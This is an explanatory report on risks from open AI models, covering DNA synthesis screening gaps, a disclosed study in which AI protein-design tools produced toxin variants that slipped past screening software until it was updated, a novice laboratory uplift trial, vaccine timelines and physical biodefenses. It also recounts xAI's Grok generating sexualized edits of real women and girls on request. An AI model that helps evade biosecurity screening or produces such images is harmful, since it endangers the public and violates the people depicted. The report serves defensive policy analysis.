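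Software can clear most routine orders on its own. When it flags an order, the supplier's staff look at the match, ask the customer what the order is for if necessary, and decide whether to fill, refuse or report it.

Staff who review flagged orders have a difficult job because real attacks are so rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large American DNA maker, says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags one legitimate order in 1,000. The staff then examine about 100 harmless orders for every malicious one. If they become used to approving flagged orders, they may approve the malicious one too. A more sensitive setting would catch more dangerous sequences, but it would also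 flag more harmless orders.

### Where screening is missing

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies took the first steps after scientists synthesized a virus from its chemical components in 2002, and they had developed screening software for DNA makers by the mid-2000s. Many large suppliers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

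*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some suppliers don't screen at all. Joining the consortium doesn't guarantee good screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled orders of concern from a fictitious organization that had no laboratory. Because customers choose where to buy, a single careless supplier can fill the orders that careful ones refuse.

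Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security, sets out its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Even if the industry met the first goal, almost a fifth of companies might still not do both checks. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which suppliers those are.

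Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, create another gap. With an ordinary DNA order, the supplier sees every sequence before shipping. A company that sells a synthesizer deals with the buyer once, and unless the machine has a screening system, nobody outside the laboratory sees what it makes afterwards. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) cites a 2023 US executive order that encouraged manufacturers to check who buys the machines.

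Screening also covers only synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many other ways to alter organisms. Border controls could stop some dangerous material that never passes through a DNA maker, but American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying the biological material they seize, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

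### A weakness that AI-designed proteins exposed

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so a design tool that changes a protein's sequence while preserving its function could defeat it. Around October 2023, a team led by Microsoft began to test whether AI had made this possible. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

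The team used open-source AI tools that design proteins. These are a different kind of model from a chatbot, and people can download many of them freely. They generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening software that suppliers use. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

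The team kept the weakness secret and worked with the makers of the screening software, most of whom issued an update before the paper appeared.

| Share of AI-designed variants that the software flagged | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the update, one of the tools | about 23% |
| After the update, average across tools, all variants | 72% |
| After the update, average across tools, variants most likely to work | 97% |

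The 23% figure, from Ticong's report, is for a single tool that did badly, so the difference between 23% and 72% is not the average improvement. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives the 97% figure and notes that some tools had detected the variants reliably from the start.

The updated tools still missed 28% of all variants on average, but a variant that no longer works as a toxin is harmless. Among those most likely to work, the tools missed 3%. The team identified that group with computer predictions and made none of the proteins, so some variants in it may be harmless and some outside it may be harmful.

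In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later tested such predictions in the laboratory, using safe proteins in place of dangerous ones. They found that AI tools could produce variants with a predicted structure close to the original, but these variants did not necessarily keep its activity. The tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection. Finding out which variants worked took considerable time, technical skill and money. An attacker would need the same resources, which makes the weakness less useful than the initial detection figures suggest. However, both studies describe the design tools of 2025 or earlier, and better tools could change the result.

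The episode is unusually good evidence about how easily defenders can reduce the risk from open models. Nobody could recall the design tools, which were already public, but defenders still reduced the danger considerably by updating the screening software. They had two advantages. Only a few companies make screening tools, so one update can protect every supplier that uses that tool, though it doesn't help with suppliers who don't screen. The people who found the weakness were also on the defenders' side and waited to publish.

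Suppliers will need to keep updating their screening as design tools improve. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss more AI-generated agents over time and recommends standardized screening that uses AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers judge an order. The watermark is still a proof of concept, and it is present only if the design tool adds it, so suppliers can't assume that an unmarked sequence is natural or safe.

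### What the law required in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA). It is a condition on federal money. People and institutions that receive federal funding for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers only. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

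- It screens every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- It verifies its customers.
- It reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.

The policy replaces an April 2024 framework that also made screening a condition of research funding but relied largely on suppliers to certify their own compliance. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test software and suppliers with simulated attacks. The screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

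A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Because the rules are tied to federal payments, the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, can also apply.

Little of this protects anyone yet, because the government is phasing the policy in over 340 days and it won't take full effect until October 2027. The White House issued the policy 15 months after the deadline set by the executive order that called for it. In the meantime, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official page on the older rules, announced that agencies would revise or replace them.

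The larger limitation is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells to universities may screen all its customers, since it already has a screening system, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for one. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will push companies toward screening everybody, but finds some of its key wording vague. Gronvall adds that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in use but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for all its new work.

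Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines. Major DNA makers support such a law, partly because those that screen compete with companies that save money by not screening. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

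In January, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that the European Commission had included synthesis screening in proposed biotechnology legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt the proposal before it binds any company. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024.

| Measure | Type | Who has to comply |
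|---|---|---|
| US national policy of November 2026 | Funding condition, in full effect from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Proposals | Nobody unless Congress passes them |
| EU biotechnology legislation | Proposal from the European Commission | Nobody until the EU adopts it |
| British screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |

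None of these measures, as it stood, legally required every DNA supplier to screen orders. Binding laws do cover related matters, such as the export of listed pathogens and some of their genetic material, but export laws don't require suppliers to screen domestic orders.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep access to the American market. This incentive would not apply to suppliers who don't sell there.

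### Novices in a real laboratory

If screening fails and an attacker obtains the material, they still have to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps unskilled people do such work, which had largely been a matter of speculation. The study recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

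Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols or instruction in the laboratory work. Each worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

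| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attendees only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

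Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a study of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it was likely to miss an effect even if AI helped considerably.

The other results lean toward a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and in the cell-growing task it succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in that task was statistically significant only among regular attendees. That comparison is weaker than the one between the full groups because people chose whether to keep coming. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results, which estimated that AI makes success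 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong answers about which sequences and reagents to use for assembling DNA, and a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

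The trial is relevant to open-weight models even though it tested only closed ones. Hong and colleagues used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants had roughly the freedom that a downloaded model gives. The comparison group had internet access but no AI, which is the right baseline for marginal risk. Five of the 76 novices in that group completed the core tasks, so some risk already exists without AI.

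The trial doesn't measure the chance of an attack. Participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so they never had to get past screening. They did the tasks, some in simplified form, without having to combine them into one project. An attacker's work would be harder in those respects. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours on it, study at home and ask friends for help, which the participants couldn't do.

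Participants mostly used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. As a precaution, Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly able to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The trial's intervals are too wide to show that this precaution was unnecessary.

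### Will a lack of skill keep stopping attackers?

As of July 2026, laboratory barriers still limited attackers, but several developments were weakening them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes technical barriers as falling rapidly, faster than governments can monitor and enforce the rules. Anterola and colleagues, writing in the same month, help to show where these barriers could weaken. Language models assist mainly with planning and with the knowledge needed in later stages. AI-guided laboratory automation applies to obtaining a biological agent and preparing it for use, the stages that have so far depended on physical resources and hands-on skill.

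AI assistance at the bench is the nearer of the two developments. Participants in the trial could photograph a dish of cells and ask a model what was wrong, and 60% of the AI group uploaded images. A model that watched continuously and corrected mistakes as they happened would come closer to a human teacher. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality as one way to do this. They also point to AI tools built for biology that make fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that held back their participants.

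Automation goes further, because the person no longer needs the skill at all. Adaptyv, a commercial laboratory, receives protein designs from customers, makes and tests them in an automated workflow, and returns the data. Anthropic used this service to measure how well versions of Claude design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Adaptyv's description of its service is promotional, and making a protein for a test is far from making a weapon. But people who expect the barriers to fall worry about this division of labor, in which the designer does no lab work.

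An automated laboratory that serves outside customers can also become a new checkpoint, since its staff can ask who a customer is and what a design is for, as DNA suppliers do. The danger is greater if the equipment becomes cheap enough for customers to own, because then, as with a benchtop synthesizer, no outsider could refuse the job.

Those who stress tacit skill reply that better answers from a model don't remove most of the difficulty of laboratory work. Written instructions have been available for years, and novices still fail. In the trial, advice from some of the best models of the time didn't raise the share of participants who completed the core tasks, and people learned more from watching videos. Ikonomova and colleagues found that even professionals had to do a great deal of work to learn whether an AI-designed protein functioned.

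The trial also provides evidence against that reply. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, and experts expected novices to struggle without a teacher, but 55% of the group without AI succeeded. Some skills that biologists learn from a mentor are evidently easier to learn alone than biologists thought. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected, so the need for tacit skill is a much stronger barrier at some stages than at others.

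Both sides could be right about different years. Repeating the trial with current models, more time and some automated equipment would show how much the skill barrier has weakened, and Hong and colleagues argue that policy should be based on repeated tests of this kind. Until then, a developer who releases an open-weight model has to allow for the barrier weakening while the model is still in circulation. Anterola and colleagues note that users can build open weights into autonomous tools, so a model that is harmless in a chat window this year may later direct laboratory equipment.

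Screening, with its current gaps, would then have to stop a larger share of attacks. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals' emergency preparations, which would still help after a pathogen began to spread.

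## Why is human biology harder to protect than software?

If an attacker gets past DNA screening and masters the laboratory work, the remaining defenses have to protect people's bodies. A software vendor can fix a flaw and send the same patch to every computer that runs the program. Scientists need months to test a vaccine, and health workers then have to inject people one at a time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between publication of the virus's genome and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine. Masks, cleaner air and early detection can protect people in the meantime, whatever the pathogen is, but most plans for using them on a national scale are still proposals or pilot projects.

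### A patch and a vaccine, step by step

| Step | Flaw in a program | New virus |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A developer changes the faulty code | Scientists choose a part of the virus that will train the immune system |
| Test | Computers run the patch on copies of the program | Volunteers take the vaccine, and researchers follow their health |
| Produce | The vendor copies a file | Factories make every dose under sterile conditions |
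| Deliver | Computers download the patch | Health workers transport the doses and give them one at a time |
| Correct a mistake | The user restores the old version | Nobody can take a dose back out of the body |

A developer can test a software patch thousands of times overnight, and a crash on a test machine hurts nobody. Vaccine researchers have to wait two to three weeks for a volunteer's full immune response. To learn whether the vaccine prevents disease, they usually have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. Regulators have good reason to ask for this evidence, because healthy people will receive the vaccine and nobody can reverse a bad reaction.

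Delivering vaccines adds further delays. Conventional mRNA vaccines need ultra-cold storage, which remote clinics often lack, according to *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development. People also have to agree to be vaccinated, whereas a software company can install updates automatically.

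Even a good vaccine leaves in place the weakness a virus exploits. The COVID-19 virus enters cells by attaching to ACE2, a protein that helps regulate blood pressure. A programmer could rewrite or delete a faulty entry point in software, but doctors can't redesign ACE2 in eight billion people. A vaccine instead prepares the immune system to attack the virus, and the virus can evolve until the immune system no longer recognizes it well.

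### The 326 days before the first COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, and almost all the time after that went into testing, manufacturing and review. The table shows the timeline for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first that a strict regulator authorized. The dates come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2021) and CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The last two rows show doses of all COVID-19 vaccines.

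| Event | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| First trial in people begins | April 23, 2020 | 103 |
| Large efficacy trial begins | July 27, 2020 | 198 |
| First authorization | December 2, 2020 | 326 |
| 100 million people's worth of single doses given worldwide | January 31, 2021 | 386 |
| One billion doses given | April 24, 2021 | 469 |

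COVID-19 vaccines arrived unusually fast because scientists already knew related coronaviruses, governments had invested in mRNA technology for years, and companies began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, authorities had recorded at least 65 million cases and 1.6 million deaths by the day of the first authorization.

The wait matters so much because infections can grow exponentially in the meantime. If their number doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days.

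| Doubling time | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 doublings, or about a million times | 65 doublings, far more than the world's population |
| 20 days | 5 doublings, or 32 times | 16 doublings, or about 80,000 times |
| 50 days | 2 doublings, or 4 times | 6.5 doublings, or about 90 times |

At the illustrative rate of one doubling every five days, a single infection would grow to exceed the world's population in 33 doublings, or 165 days. A real epidemic would slow before then as it ran out of people to infect, and the worst would be over before the vaccine arrived.

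Even if a vaccine arrived in 100 days, infections that doubled every five days would have grown a million-fold by then if nothing else slowed the spread. Testing, contact tracing, distancing and masks therefore have to slow it in the first months. If they stretch the doubling time to 20 days, infections grow 32-fold over the same 100 days, a reduction that faster vaccine development could not achieve alone.

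### What the 100-day goal assumes

CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for first authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen. According to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, Imperial College London researchers commissioned by CEPI estimated that meeting this goal for COVID-19 could have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

The plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new pathogen, eight weeks to test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers, and one week for emergency approval. Regulators would first approve it for the people at highest risk, based on evidence that it produces an immune response. They would find out whether it prevents disease later, as people used it.

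Most of the time saved comes from this change in the order of the evidence. CEPI calculated that developers would need 250 to 300 days if they combined the best existing practices but still had to finish an efficacy trial first. To reach 100 days, regulators must accept more uncertainty about a product for healthy people, and CEPI wants to pursue the goal only with safeguards for that risk.

The plan also needs prototype vaccines for many virus families, trial sites ready to start, factories that can switch products within days, and earlier signs of immune protection. An attacker could choose or engineer a pathogen with no good prototype vaccine. The 100 days also begin only when somebody recognizes the threat. The first COVID-19 case came about a month before the first report to the World Health Organization, which is enough time for six more doublings at the five-day rate.

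In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". An outbreak tested the target in May, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported cases of Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. The virus is a rare relative of the one that caused the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016.

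CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that on day 100 of the international emergency, two vaccines were still in early safety trials and no vaccine had been approved. Parts of the response were very fast. The Serum Institute of India made the first trial doses of an Oxford University vaccine in two weeks, and volunteers received the first experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case. But researchers had little earlier data on this virus, and border agreements delayed the transport of samples. Researchers also still couldn't measure immune responses quickly, which the 100-day plan depends on.

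The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on November 30, 199 days after the government declared the outbreak. Pfizer and BioNTech had reached the same stage 198 days after the COVID-19 genome was published. By the time the Oxford trial began, the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), so manufacturing did not delay the vaccine.

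Bundibugyo virus had meanwhile caused 12,366 confirmed cases, 6,082 of them fatal, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Confirmed cases had grown by about 70% in the preceding 11 weeks. If they had doubled every five days, they would have doubled 15 times in that period.

### Defenses that work against an unknown pathogen

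Physical defenses don't depend on a vaccine because every pathogen has to enter the body somehow. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defense against catastrophic pandemics, identifies breathing as the hardest route to protect, since people can boil water and wash surfaces but can't stop inhaling.

**Respirators.** A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 100, the wearer inhales 1% of the particles. The essay gives these estimates:

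| Equipment | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask, with a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that supplies filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |

Elastomeric masks last over ten years in storage, and a wearer can use one for six months without changing the filters. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that filter air in both directions by a factor of 100, only about one in 10,000 particles gets through both masks.

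Between 12 and 45 million Americans might have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Masks for 40 million of them at $50 each would cost $2 billion. *The Four Pillars* suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, but that works out to less than $17 per mask, which is below the price in the essay's table. A national stockpile on this scale is still a recommendation. The masks must also fit, and people need safe places to take them off to eat and sleep.

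Filters can remove particles from indoor air without anyone having to identify them. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every vital American workplace have equipment that cleans the air as much as replacing it 2.5 times an hour would. In an office that already gets one air change an hour, this would bring the total to 3.5 and reduce the steady concentration of particles by about 71%, if the air mixes evenly. Filtration does less for two people talking face to face.

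Portable air cleaners are already on sale, so the speed of this defense depends on how quickly enough of them can be made and installed. In an emergency, people could also release triethylene glycol, a vapor that kills pathogens. The United States produces enough each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, but *The Four Pillars* calls for more research on whether this would be safe and effective.

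Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths between 200 and 235 nanometers, which hardly penetrates skin or eyes. Older germicidal lamps use longer wavelengths that can damage both, so installers usually aim them at the upper part of a room. Huang (2025), in *Lighting The Way*, sees particular promise in hospitals, where far-UVC lamps could disinfect the air while people are present.

Wide use has to wait for more lamps and for better evidence from everyday use, which is still limited. PreMiEr, a microbiome research center, describes a trial in two Bolivian hospitals that assigns sinks to working lamps or identical dummies. The researchers published their plan in 2026 and have no results yet. They will measure drug-resistant bacteria on surfaces and in the air, so even a good result wouldn't show how much the lamps reduce the spread of a respiratory virus. According to Works in Progress'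 *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, manufacturers hesitate to pay for clinical trials that would help their competitors equally.

**Wastewater and metagenomic monitoring.** An ordinary test checks for one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. This is especially important if people spread a disease for weeks before they feel ill. Pilot projects exist, but Patel and colleagues propose a much larger system, which would read 145 billion short genetic fragments a day in aircraft wastewater from ten major airports, and 16 million longer ones in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

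*The Four Pillars* proposes a system that aims to detect any new pathogen a month before most people would catch it. If infections double every three days, they grow about 1,000-fold in a month, so the system would have to raise the alarm when about 0.1% of people had caught the disease, which is already eight million people worldwide. The essay estimates that a first version could run by the end of 2027 for under $100 million a year. Detection protects people only if masks and other measures are ready.

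**Broad-spectrum drugs.** An antiviral that worked against a whole family of viruses could treat patients before a vaccine existed. Such drugs are much harder to find than broad-spectrum antibiotics because viruses have few parts in common and rely on the patient's own cells to multiply. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports few candidates, mostly at early stages, and notes that the United States closed its Antiviral Drug Discovery centers in 2025. A new international coalition planned to start with two virus families in 2026. The Secretariat's *Accelerating Action for Pandemic Preparedness in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that doctors had no medicine ready when the Bundibugyo outbreak began. A candidate discovered now would need years of testing.

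### What AI has accelerated

AI has sped up vaccine and drug design. Language models help researchers find new uses for existing drugs and design antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognize. MIT's VaxSeer helps choose which flu strains a vaccine should target. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* called for more American investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatment.

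For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, though, vaccine design was already the shortest step. An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved a day and a half. Lurie and Kelland (2026) argue in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that a quick design achieves little if factories, trials, regulators and funding don't keep pace.

AI could save more time on diseases such as HIV, where nobody knows what a good vaccine looks like, or by helping to build prototype vaccines before an outbreak. It might also learn to predict from early blood samples whether a vaccine will protect people, which would shorten the eight weeks of testing in CEPI's plan. Regulators would first need to see such predictions hold up in ordinary trials. AI has not shortened the time a body takes to develop immunity or show a delayed side effect, and health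 workers still have to reach each patient.

### Will attackers keep the advantage?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that biology currently favors attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes their reasons. Pathogens spread faster than people can make vaccines. Creating a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions. An attacker can choose from over 1,500 known human pathogens or use an engineered one, and can try again after a failure. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

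More investment may not correct the imbalance between attack and defense in biology, though it can in software. In the models of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment in finding software flaws helps attackers at first but eventually helps defenders. The intuition is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find and remove the ones an attacker would use. In biology, discovering another way to infect human cells doesn't remove that vulnerability.

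Supporters of physical defenses accept much of this but think defenders would do better if they stopped preparing for one pathogen at a time. A respirator doesn't have to match any of the 1,500 pathogens, and it still works when the attacker tries again. Two billion dollars is thousands of times what an attack might cost, but a rich country can afford it. Patel and colleagues, also at RAND, judged physical protection plausible even in near-worst cases. Patel also co-wrote the report on attackers' advantages, but the two conclusions are compatible because that report describes the present balance, while the work on physical protection describes what a country could build.

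The optimistic case is weakest in its assumptions about human behavior. Patel and colleagues assume swift government action and wide public cooperation. *The Four Pillars* expects people to wear their masks properly if infection means certain death. But a disease that kills one person in a hundred could kill tens of millions without frightening everybody into wearing a respirator all day.

According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees an asymmetry favoring attack in biology but finds it conceivable that technology will shift the balance toward defense. Strong defenses might also discourage attacks, because an adversary who expects an attack to fail has less reason to try. Harvard's Belfer Center calls this "deterrence by resilience." It should influence a government that wants a military advantage more than it influences a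 group that wants to kill as many people as it can.

### Software that can't easily be patched

The contrast with biology is weaker for software inside long-lived machines. A hospital infusion pump or a valve controller at a water plant may run for decades. Once the maker stops supporting it, often the only real fix is for technicians to replace the machines one site at a time, much as nurses vaccinate people one by one. Toner warns in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that improving the security practices of critical infrastructure providers could be extremely difficult.

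Engineers still have options that doctors lack. They can disconnect a controller from the internet, test an attack on an identical one, and eventually replace it with a redesigned one. If they can't change the controller, they can put a firewall in front of it, which protects it as a respirator protects a person. Some biological defenses, such as the 2025 update to DNA screening software, spread as easily as a patch. A developer who counts on quick repairs to offset an open model's hacking ability therefore needs to know how much of the software at risk can be repaired remotely.

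## Which harms are complete once the model has produced its output?

Most misuse, such as fraud or a biological attack, needs further steps after the model has answered, which give mail filters, banks or DNA suppliers a chance to intervene. But a sexual image of a real person made without consent does harm as soon as it exists. If a man makes such an image of a colleague on his own laptop, he has already wronged her. The same is true of sexual abuse imagery of a child.

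Later defenses still matter, because an image does more damage when it spreads. But these defenses can only limit the harm, so ease of defense matters less here than for spam or software flaws.

### Creation, possession, distribution and extortion

Suppose a student makes a sexual image of a classmate, keeps it on his phone, posts it in a group chat, and then threatens to send it to her parents unless she pays him. All four acts harm her, and different people can respond to each.

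| Stage | Harm to the victim | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Someone has made a sexual image of her without her consent | Police and courts, if they learn of it |
| Possession | He can look at the image or share it whenever he likes | Police who search the phone |
| Distribution | Other people see it, and copies may circulate for years | Platforms, web hosts, police |
| Extortion | She lives under a threat, and may pay or send real images | Support services, platforms, banks, police |

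Suppose people make 1,000 such images, each of a different woman, and try to post 100 of them. If platforms block 90, strangers see 10 images instead of 100. That spares 90 women a public humiliation, but all 1,000 have still had sexual images made of them. Even a perfect filter on every platform could not bring the added harm of a release back to zero here, as a better spam filter could for spam.

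Extortion requires further steps after the image is generated, so more people can interrupt it. But AI makes extortion easier to start, because the criminal no longer has to obtain a real image. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has described cases in which people used fabricated images to pressure children for money or more images, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

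### Why open image models add risk

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here because of what open models changed, although the harm itself was not new. People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others, and before the current models existed, a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women.

First, people can fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it depicts one specific person. Once somebody shares the customized model, others can use it without Photoshop skills. Second, many image models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, where no company can see how they are used. Third, nobody can withdraw copies already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping the spread of general-purpose image models was not feasible, but that acting against models customized for this purpose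 was both feasible and warranted.

Later evidence supports their account of which tools offenders use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reports the same preference in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn one another against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company running the model might trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use such models.

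### The Grok episode

A hosted model can do the same harm if its operator allows it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in underwear or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the victim's own photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. That count included pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the images were probably legal.

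X first limited image generation to paying users and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These changes did nothing for women whose images had already been made. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. An open-weight model has no single operator who could make such changes or answer to a regulator.

The episode affects the baseline for marginal risk. An open image model adds a large risk compared with a well-guarded hosted one. Compared with a hosted model that makes fake nude images of strangers on request, it adds less risk from casual users, but still a great deal from offenders who avoid hosted services because they fear being traced.

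### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 count

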